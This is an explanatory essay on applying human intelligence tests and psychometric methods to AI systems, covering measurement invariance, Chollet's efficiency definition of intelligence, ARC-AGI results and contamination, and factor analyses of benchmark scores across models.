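Question 17 requires the test-taker to apply conservation of matter to a whole experiment, not just to the metal in it. About half the students got it wrong, but the chatbots almost never did. Question 6 relies on a diagram that leaves out the solvent molecules. Students knew how to read it, but chatbots often didn't. The two groups had similar average scores, so a teacher who saw only the averages would badly misjudge how either group would do on a test with more diagrams.

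These are not IQ tests, and the 120 chatbot results come from only six models, three of them older versions that did much worse than the new ones. The newer models may also have seen some of the questions in training. Zeinfeld and colleagues add that some of the flagged differences may arise because the tests draw on several abilities at once. Even then, a total score is misleading if people and machines reach it with different mixtures of abilities. But the method flagged only 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions, so invariance may hold for part of a test, and a comparison based on that part would be fairer.

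In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) gave models questions on four of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The answers were scored both by exact match with the expected answer and by an AI judge that decided whether they contained the right idea. On crystallised knowledge, every model scored 100% by exact match but only 25% to 62% according to the judge. Reddy concludes that human cognitive frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

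Faulty scoring is a much more likely explanation. An answer that exactly matches the expected one must also contain the right idea, so the judge's scores should have been at least as high as the exact-match scores. In Reddy's own example, a model replies in a full sentence that the capital of France is Paris and gets zero for exact match, which contradicts the 100%. Under the judge's printed instructions, correct and incorrect answers both score 1.0.

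The IQs make no sense either. Claude 3 Opus did at least as well as GPT-4 on all four abilities under both scoring methods, yet its IQ is 85 and GPT-4's is 99. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121 by one formula and 81 by another. Reddy also doesn't give the human average and spread, which are needed to calculate an IQ. These results are no reason to think that human frameworks are a poor fit for language models, though that may still be true.

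### What human tests can still do

A test can be useful without measurement invariance. Burden argues that the point of evaluating an AI system is to predict how it will perform in use, and a score can do that whatever it measures. In the worked example, the model's 26 points correctly predict its result on the new task once somebody has found the equation for models, which requires data on how their scores relate to their other results. The prediction would be less precise than for a person, because a low loading leaves more of the score to error, but it would still have some value. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) calls IQ scores very fruitful for people but their usefulness for AI highly debatable, because a system that does well on the test may not do well in real environments.

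Human tests also provide a familiar yardstick. If a model solves puzzles that defeat 99% of people, that is a fact about the model, and it will surprise anybody who thought machines couldn't do it. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), a review of programs that solve such puzzles, says that they are better than people at solving the tests, but does not conclude that this makes them more intelligent. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can be informative and that benchmarks have driven progress, but they object to treating the results as measurements of a human trait.

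Researchers can also keep the methods of psychometrics but replace the tests. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2023) propose three stages. Researchers first identify the abilities that explain how AI systems perform, either from theory or by factor analysis of the systems' results. They then write test items that depend on those abilities and little else. Finally, they check on AI systems that the scores are consistent and predict something of interest. For a medical assistant, the abilities might be clinical reasoning and communication, and the scores might be used to predict user satisfaction.

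The abilities that indicate intelligence may differ between machines and people. Processing speed, for example, is an indicator of intelligence in people. But Wang and colleagues point out that smaller language models usually run faster than larger ones, and nobody thinks this makes them more intelligent.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) puts much of this programme into practice. It uses 18 scales to describe what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on these scales, describes how a language model uses a written rubric to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. Researchers can use the questions a system gets right and wrong to estimate its level on each ability and predict its performance on tasks it has not attempted. These levels do not depend on any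 comparison group. Burden calls such measures criterion-referenced and gives the example of reporting the largest maze a system can reliably solve, rather than ranking it against others.

Newer tests follow the usual steps of test construction more closely. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) describes 54 items that cover nine dimensions of AI cognition. The developers revised the items over several versions and checked each version with factor analysis on a new set of roughly 2,000 responses. They had to address items on which nearly every response scored the same and items that had drifted from the ability they were meant to measure. The latest version had acceptable to good results on all nine dimensions.

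A test designed from first principles can still fail to measure a machine's intelligence. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo helped devise a series-completion test that defined each item's difficulty as the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but a 960-line program later did slightly better than people on the test.

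### What a valid machine IQ would require

Tests built only for AI avoid these difficulties because they don't compare AI with people. Anyone who wants to make that comparison and call the result an IQ has to show that the score means the same for a machine as for a person.

To compare scores, researchers would first need results from a representative sample of people who took the same puzzles in the same form, whether pictures or descriptions. Lott's offline puzzles lack such results. Researchers would also need results from many AI systems that differ in more than name, because one model's answers cannot show how strongly an item depends on ability across models. They could then estimate each item's intercept and loading separately for people and for machines, and compare scores only on items where the estimates agree. They would also have to rule out that the models had trained on similar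 puzzles.

The score would also have to support the inferences that people draw from a person's IQ. If a person with an IQ of 136 is likely to have a large vocabulary, learn a new job quickly and understand a riddle, a model with the same score should be about as likely to do each of these. If the model were far better than such a person at some things and far worse at others, its score would mislead people about its abilities, even if it were good at many things.

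Sühr and colleagues also require, following the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-authors, that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is hard to establish in people, because researchers can't give someone slightly more reasoning ability and see whether they solve more puzzles. They could attempt a similar experiment with AI systems by training otherwise identical models with and without practice on matrix puzzles, then checking whether any gain in puzzle scores comes with better reasoning on other tasks.

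## Do high scores show intelligence or practice?

AI developers can give a model far more practice than a person could get in a lifetime, so a high score may reflect training more than an ability to handle something new. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built a theory of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He also created a test designed so that practice wouldn't help. Language models initially scored 0% on it, but the best reached 100% on its third version in late 2026, which severely tested his theory.

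### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet's first example is chess. In the 1970s many people thought that playing chess well took the whole range of human reasoning, so a machine that beat the world champion would need something similar. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and what its engineers learned was of little use outside similar board games. People had mistakenly applied to a machine an inference that works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with some more general ability, which they could also have used to learn something else.

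Developers can give a machine skill without that general ability, either by writing in the knowledge themselves or by supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of game situations. In a new situation, it copies the move stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well and would still be useless at everything else. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's 100 or more characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

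Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency, or "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Priors are what the learner knows at the start. In simplified form, the contribution of one task is

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much people value them. The quantities other than skill refer to the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program the learner already has. Experience is the useful new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if the learner had only its starting knowledge and the shortest program that works perfectly on the training examples.

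Suppose two systems know equally little about a new board game at the start, and both end up winning 80% of their games. One needed 50 games of practice and the other 50,000. With invented but plausible values, the formula gives:

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Intelligence on this task | 2.0 | 0.5 |

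The two systems would tie on a leaderboard, but the fast learner would be four times as intelligent by Chollet's measure. A third system with the complete solution built in would score zero on that measure, because it would not need to generalise.

Nobody can calculate these values for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and says that other definitions may be just as valid.

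Psychologists make a related distinction between intelligence tests and achievement tests, which measure what someone has learned. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai applied this distinction to machines in *Defining intelligence* (2024). They define intelligence as the maximum capacity to achieve new goals, and argue that a system trained on the kind of task used to test it shows artificial achievement or expertise instead. Their definition is more lenient than Chollet's because extensive practice on other things doesn't count against a system, as long as the goal is new.

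### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and later renamed it ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the test's makers define as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker draws the answer from scratch, and every cell must be right.

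The tasks involve no words or facts. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, a sense of small numbers and some basic geometry. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically acquire this knowledge before age four. Each task has its own rule, and the official scores come from hidden tasks.

Version 2 keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task, or uses symbols whose meaning the test-taker must infer. Version 3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. The player sees a grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must discover what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes all three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

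| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Harder grid puzzles | Games without instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes, at most about 20 |
| Human baseline | Two people scored 97% and 98% | At least two people solved each task | At least two of ten people finished each game |
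| What earns points | Correct grids | Correct grids | Finishing levels in few moves |

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of versions 2 and 3, but a typical person might score lower. A game could stay in version 3 even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed.

Version 3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because it counts moves, a rough measure of how much experience a player needed. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the AI system's number of moves, then squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. Later levels count more than early ones.

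### From 0% to 100%

Scores on version 1 stayed low for five years. In 2020 the winning program in a public contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of operations its programmers had written. Language models did worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying they rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* puts the first run at around $200 a task, so the second would be about $34,000 a task if cost rose in proportion to computing.

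| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | o3 | 1 | 75.7% | about $200 a task |
| March 2025 | o3, low setting | 2 | about 4% | |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 2 | 24% | $0.20 a task |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 31% | $0.81 a task |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 2 | 54% | $31 a task |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 2 | 91.25% | |
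| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 3 | 62.7% | about $475 a game |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own settings | 3 | 99.9% | about $340 a game |

Version 2 is now nearly solved, and the contest systems do well on it while running offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on version 2's public leaderboard with an open model and 12 hours on four modest graphics chips, or 12 minutes of chip time for each of the contest's 240 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four contest teams passed 85% on the private tasks, the threshold for the grand prize.

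Version 3 stayed hard for AI models for about five months. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI then noticed that the official setup was lowering its models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning from move to move and condense long histories. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, so the test conditions probably caused some of the early failures.

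The foundation now reports two scores for each model. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it can use its developer's memory features. Late in 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with those features and 70.3% without them, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. Memory features explain much of the difference between the setups, but not the rise from under 1% to 81.2% in the standard setup, where models can't use them.

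### How the puzzles became practisable

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet calls the o3 result "a genuine breakthrough" and denies that brute force explains it. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported that he also expected o3 to score under 30% on version 2 of the benchmark, while a smart person would score over 95%. His prediction about o3 was correct.

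By January 2026 Chollet and his colleagues had a more sceptical explanation for the rising scores. If the hidden tasks are too similar to the public ones, a model that has trained on a lot of public material can do well on them without being as good at unfamiliar problems. They believe this has happened with versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, deliberately or not. Their evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning the test or any colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's colour code. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, though Chollet and his colleagues admit that they cannot tell how much it helped. In April the *ARC-AGI-3* report described how a model could get far more practice than the public tasks provide. The model writes new puzzles in the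 same style, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model is likely to have practised something similar to a hidden task.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or near copies of them. It may be one reason o3 scored 20 points lower on Tracking AI's offline puzzles than on the public ones. Researchers get cleaner evidence by writing new questions to match an old test. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models' scores fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, but the leading models' scores barely fell.

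Altering known questions can lower scores further. Also in 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that models did worse on GSM8K problems when only the numbers changed. Adding a relevant-sounding sentence that didn't affect the answer cut some scores by up to 65%. A model that had only memorised answers would have failed once the numbers changed, so these models had learned methods, but fragile ones. The models tested are now several generations old.

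People who build software around a model can also supply the practice. In one version 3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% inside software whose designers had studied a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the software. The *ARC-AGI-3* report attributes such gains to the designers' intelligence, and the model's failure on the other game supports that interpretation.

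To address these problems, the foundation made the hidden games in version 3 differ in kind from the 25 public ones and rejected pairs of games that a single short program could solve. It also expected models to need far more moves than people, even when the models won. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of moves among players who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

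In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovation belonged to science fiction. By September, they looked wrong about at least the efficient adaptation. The foundation still does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. It points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and goals, and it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

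Chollet's 2024 criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI. By that standard, replacing a beaten test is part of the method. Version 3 lasted only a short time, which suggests that such tasks are getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. Regular people also find it hard to come up with those, so it may be a different kind of test.

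### People practise too

People take tests after years of schooling. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* cites the College Board's figure of a 115-point gain on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from 20 hours of practice. That is roughly half a standard deviation, though some of the gain would probably have come without the practice. IQ tests also reward learning, since they include vocabulary and arithmetic, which are crystallised abilities. A large vocabulary is still informative about a person because most people of the same age and country have had broadly similar chances to acquire one. This doesn't hold when comparing a person with an AI system trained on a large part of the internet.

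Evolution gave people a head start too, but it cannot have included much factual knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, while the training text of a large language model runs to many terabytes. Chollet adds that evolution can record only features of the world that stay the same for very long periods. People inherit mostly a small stock of core knowledge and a very good way of learning.

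Chollet argues that that inherited way of learning is people's intelligence, and that a fair test should adjust only for inherited knowledge. The same must then hold for machines. If training on thousands of games teaches a model how to work out the next one, part of what it has acquired is a way of learning, which a fair test should count as intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it acquired something like this. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact algebra of its own and used them to plan its moves.

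The weakest point of the 2019 argument is Chollet's assumption that more data would improve a system's skill at a task without changing its ability to generalise. He was right about the systems of the time. Even in 2026, according to the foundation, models that answer without first reasoning at length do poorly on version 1. But training models to reason seems to have given them some general learning ability. Outsiders don't know how many similar games GPT-6 Astra was trained on, so they can't tell how much of its result comes from that ability and how much from familiarity.

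Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Applied strictly, this rule would disqualify all these models. By that rule, ARC-AGI can show that a language model solves new puzzles quickly, but not that it is more intelligent than a person who does the same with less preparation.

### A system that has practised everything

A system might also have practised so widely that it seldom needed to learn anything new. Chollet's formula would put its intelligence near zero even if it diagnosed patients and wrote software better than anyone alive, which is an odd use of the word "intelligence". A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) sensibly accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

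Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality, a system's average performance across a wide range of tasks. They point out that users in blind comparisons do not always prefer the models that do better on ARC-AGI. That is weak evidence, because users also reward style. Their proposal does suit the well-practised system, which would get full credit for everything it can do.

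Wide practice is a good substitute for learning only when new tasks resemble old ones. Unsolved research problems are a strong test of this because their answers cannot be in the training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did so badly on version 3, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Memorised answers cannot explain this result or the solutions AI systems have since found to other open problems.

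Practice may still explain a good deal. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning works where a model has plenty of knowledge and an automatic way to check its answers, and mathematics offers both. They say human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way, but mathematicians spend a decade or more acquiring the knowledge they reason with, which may weaken the contrast. Proving an open conjecture counts as intelligence under Gignac and Szodorai's definition, because the goal is new and the amount of earlier study doesn't matter. Under Chollet's definition, it depends on how much of the proof was already implicit in what the model had learned, which nobody knows how to measure.

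### How much data people and models need

The clearest human advantage is in learning from scratch. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the models received about 270,000 times as many words as the child. The comparison is imperfect, because the models also learned more than 100 languages and much law, medicine and programming, while the child could also learn by seeing, touching and talking to people. But even if adjusting for these differences made the ratio a hundred times smaller, it would still be in the thousands.

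Games give a similar result. A professional who played Dota 2 ten hours a day for ten years would have about four years of continuous play, roughly a ten-thousandth of what OpenAI Five needed.

Some small systems learn from far less data. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no previous training. It learns each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples in about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of version 1's evaluation tasks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest rule that fits the examples. It solves 13.33% of version 2's public tasks, at $0.000035 per task. In 2026 a larger network, with 76 million adjustable numbers and also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. These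 systems use far fewer resources than language models, but they solve only one kind of puzzle.

After training, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as the median successful human player in a game it had not seen before. So the best models learn very inefficiently during training, but afterwards they learn more efficiently than people, at least in games like this.

High scores are still expensive for AI systems. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

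## Do AI systems have a general factor of their own?

Researchers treat each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test to find out whether machines show the positive manifold seen in people, in which those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Models' scores correlate more strongly than people's, but much of the correlation arises because newer and larger models do better at almost everything. A dimension that separates strong models from weak ones may also have little to do with how people differ.

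### Turning correlations into a percentage

Most of these studies report how much of the variation in scores lies along a single dimension. A simplified case shows where the percentages come from. Suppose that *k* tests each have a variance of 1 and that every pair correlates at *r*. The sum of the *k* scores has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, where the first part comes from the tests themselves and the second from the pairs. Statisticians divide the sum by √*k* to put it on the same footing as a single test, which divides its variance by *k*. The result is the first principal component, the weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible. All the tests together have a variance of *k*, so its share is

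share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

Human cognitive tests correlate at about 0.475 on average, so the first component of twelve such tests would account for 52% of the variance. That share would be 81% for twelve tests that correlate at 0.79, as some AI benchmarks do, and 8% for twelve unrelated tests. Using fewer tests also makes one dimension look more dominant. With only five human tests, the share would be 58%.

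A general factor is a slightly different quantity because it excludes variance specific to a single test. If the correlations between tests all equal *r*, the general factor's share of the variance is also *r*, which is 47.5% for the human tests.

### Stronger correlations than in people

Ilić and Gignac used March 2024 results on 12 tests from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The results covered 3,862 models, but many were slight variants of one another, and removing the near-duplicates left 591. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

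The researchers had expected the tests to group into four of the broad abilities that psychologists find in people: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. But the models' results showed only one narrower factor beyond the general factor, and it combined reading with knowledge. Scores on law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on medicine and health. The correlation would presumably be much lower among people, since few have time to train as both a lawyer and a doctor, while a language model's training text covers both fields.

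Part of the gap between the models' average correlation of 0.73 and the human 0.475 comes from measuring the models more precisely. Random error weakens correlations, and the AI tests contain little of it. They had a median of 300 questions, which would exhaust a person, and a median reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error. The reliability of Wechsler subtests averages 0.88 according to the test manual and perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing each average correlation by the reliability gives a rough estimate of the correlation without error. The estimate is about 0.75 for the models and between 0.54 and 0.63 for people, so a smaller gap remains.

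The selection of tests probably matters too. None of the 12 involved spatial reasoning, and similar tests correlate more strongly. Ilić and Gignac point out that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scale correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They nonetheless call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than general intelligence, because they would expect general intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

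Other datasets give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models, and takes this as a sign that the benchmarks overlap. The research organisation Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which led it to build a single scale for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, correlate at 0.79, and two from different categories at 0.68. A note on the method gives these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake. So a model's result on one mathematics benchmark predicts its coding results almost as well as its other mathematics results.

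*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The structure that treats the benchmarks as unrelated fitted worst by a standard measure. The paper settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It also warns that the sample is less informative than its size suggests, because many of the models are modified copies of a small number of originals.

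### Newer and larger models do better at everything

Suppose a psychologist gave a dozen tests to children aged six to sixteen and ignored their ages. The older children would do better on every test, so the tests would correlate strongly even if they were unrelated among children of the same age. IQ norms avoid this by comparing people with others of their own age. Studies of AI models usually pool models released years apart, so their test scores could correlate for a similar reason.

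Release dates alone could produce a general factor as strong as the human one. If release date accounts for half the variance in every score, and the other half is unrelated across tests, any two tests will correlate at 0.5. The first component of twelve such tests would then account for 54% of the variance, slightly more than for twelve human tests.

Krakauer tried to measure how much they contribute. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing, and only 19 models have results on all five of the main benchmarks. On those five, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Krakauer then subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The remaining correlations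 were all positive and averaged 0.71, and the first component fell to 77%, the value the formula gives for five tests with that average correlation. In these data, release date inflates the general factor, but most of it remains after the time trend is removed.

The result is less clear for newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the public leaderboard of the company Artificial Analysis from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as how long it reasons. Of these, 421 had enough results to include, and 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among the 96, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

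Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the main factor. In a three-factor version of the analysis, subtracting the time trend lowered the main factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had decided in advance to call the drop substantial only if it reached 15 points, and reported the 14.9-point drop as failing that test. The narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points, which is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points.

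Subtracting the trend also removes some real progress, as Zhu acknowledges, because newer models have better training data and methods. Whether to make the adjustment depends on the question. The adjusted figures are the better guide for somebody choosing between two models released in the same month, who needs to know how models of the same age differ.

Model size has a similar effect to age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 kinds of task, such as spotting logical fallacies or answering questions about a table of penguins. The main factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a proxy for size. But taking size into account lowered the average correlation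 between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about the human level.

Kearns also offers a statistical model that includes size, in which two factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replace the dominant one. The split seems to come from rescaling the scores rather than from including size, because the same analysis without size gives 41% and 37% when it uses the same rescaled scores. The rescaling stretches differences near the top and bottom of a test, where scores bunch together. How dominant one factor looks can therefore depend on the units of the scores.

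Ilić and Gignac found that size correlated at 0.54 with general ability across their 591 models, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance in scores to size. Later models have tended to be larger, and the companies behind the leading models mostly keep their parameter counts secret, so nobody can yet say exactly how much of the general factor is explained by size and how much by release date.

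### How many dimensions?

A large first component does not rule out others. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (how well a model predicts raw text). Together the factors explained 82% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The sample was small and the fit was poor, with an index of 0.70 where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

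Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests. In that study, it correlated positively with reasoning ability (0.44) and negatively with the ability to predict raw text (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, it improved one ability and weakened the other, which a single underlying ability cannot explain.

Studies since then have disagreed widely on the number of dimensions:

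| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | 8 |

More varied tests can yield more separate dimensions, and so can a looser rule for counting them. Krakauer and Zhu keep a dimension only if it is larger than nearly all of those found in same-sized tables of random numbers. The second largest dimension in Zhu's data fell far below that threshold. Maimon and colleagues use a looser rule, keeping any dimension that explains more of the variation in scores than a single test would. They do not claim that eight is the correct number, and they call the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". Their dimensions can still be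 informative, since two models with almost identical user ratings (1322 and 1316) had quite different profiles across the eight.

Krakauer thinks that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks. Among seven released in the following six months, it accounted for 77%. These samples are too small to support the conclusion. With seven models, a true correlation of 0.9 can easily appear as anything from below 0.5 to above 0.98. The hint of a second factor after September 2024, when the first models that reason at length appeared, comes from four models on four benchmarks. Krakauer concedes that this is too little data to test its significance.

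The same paper reports trade-offs between abilities, such as knowledge and programming. After Krakauer subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations among the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. That average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction itself would produce about the same figure. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and when one is high the others have to be low on average. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

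Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines a wider range of tasks, including questions about videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, far less than the 79% and 90% in the other two analyses. The variety of tasks probably explains part of the difference, though the analysis also had to estimate many missing scores from similar models.

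The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weight to tests of carrying out long tasks on a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics problems. The author was unsure what this represented until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so it was nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software and act on a computer, and these had not become equally exceptional at mathematics.

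Zhu ran two tests of whether benchmarks modelled on paid work measure anything that a general score misses. Four of the 12 benchmarks were of this kind, including GDPval, which compares pieces of professional work head to head, and a simulated bank where the model has to follow the bank's rules.

In the structural test, the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, because only one factor was larger than chance would produce after the adjustment for release date. The predictive test leaves out one benchmark at a time and predicts the models' scores on it from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in the four work benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. It appeared only with linear prediction methods, which worked best overall. With two methods based on decision trees, the three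 factors did worse than the plain average.

The two tests can give different results because a dimension counts as a factor only if it stands out from random noise, which is hard with 96 models. A weaker dimension can fail that test and still improve predictions a little. The improvement was no smaller for the eight benchmarks unrelated to paid work, so Zhu's data do not show that professional tasks need a special ability. In these data, one number accounts for most, but not all, of the differences between AI models.

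### What makes the scores rise together

In people, *g* may cause test scores or only summarise them, and Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for machines. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies all the tasks, so a developer who improves it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

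One possible explanation is that nearly all the models have the same architecture, a type of neural network called the transformer. This could explain why differences in, for example, size or the amount of training affect many abilities at once. If a model uses one network for every task, enlarging that network may well improve its performance on all of them. The shared architecture cannot by itself explain why some models do better than others.

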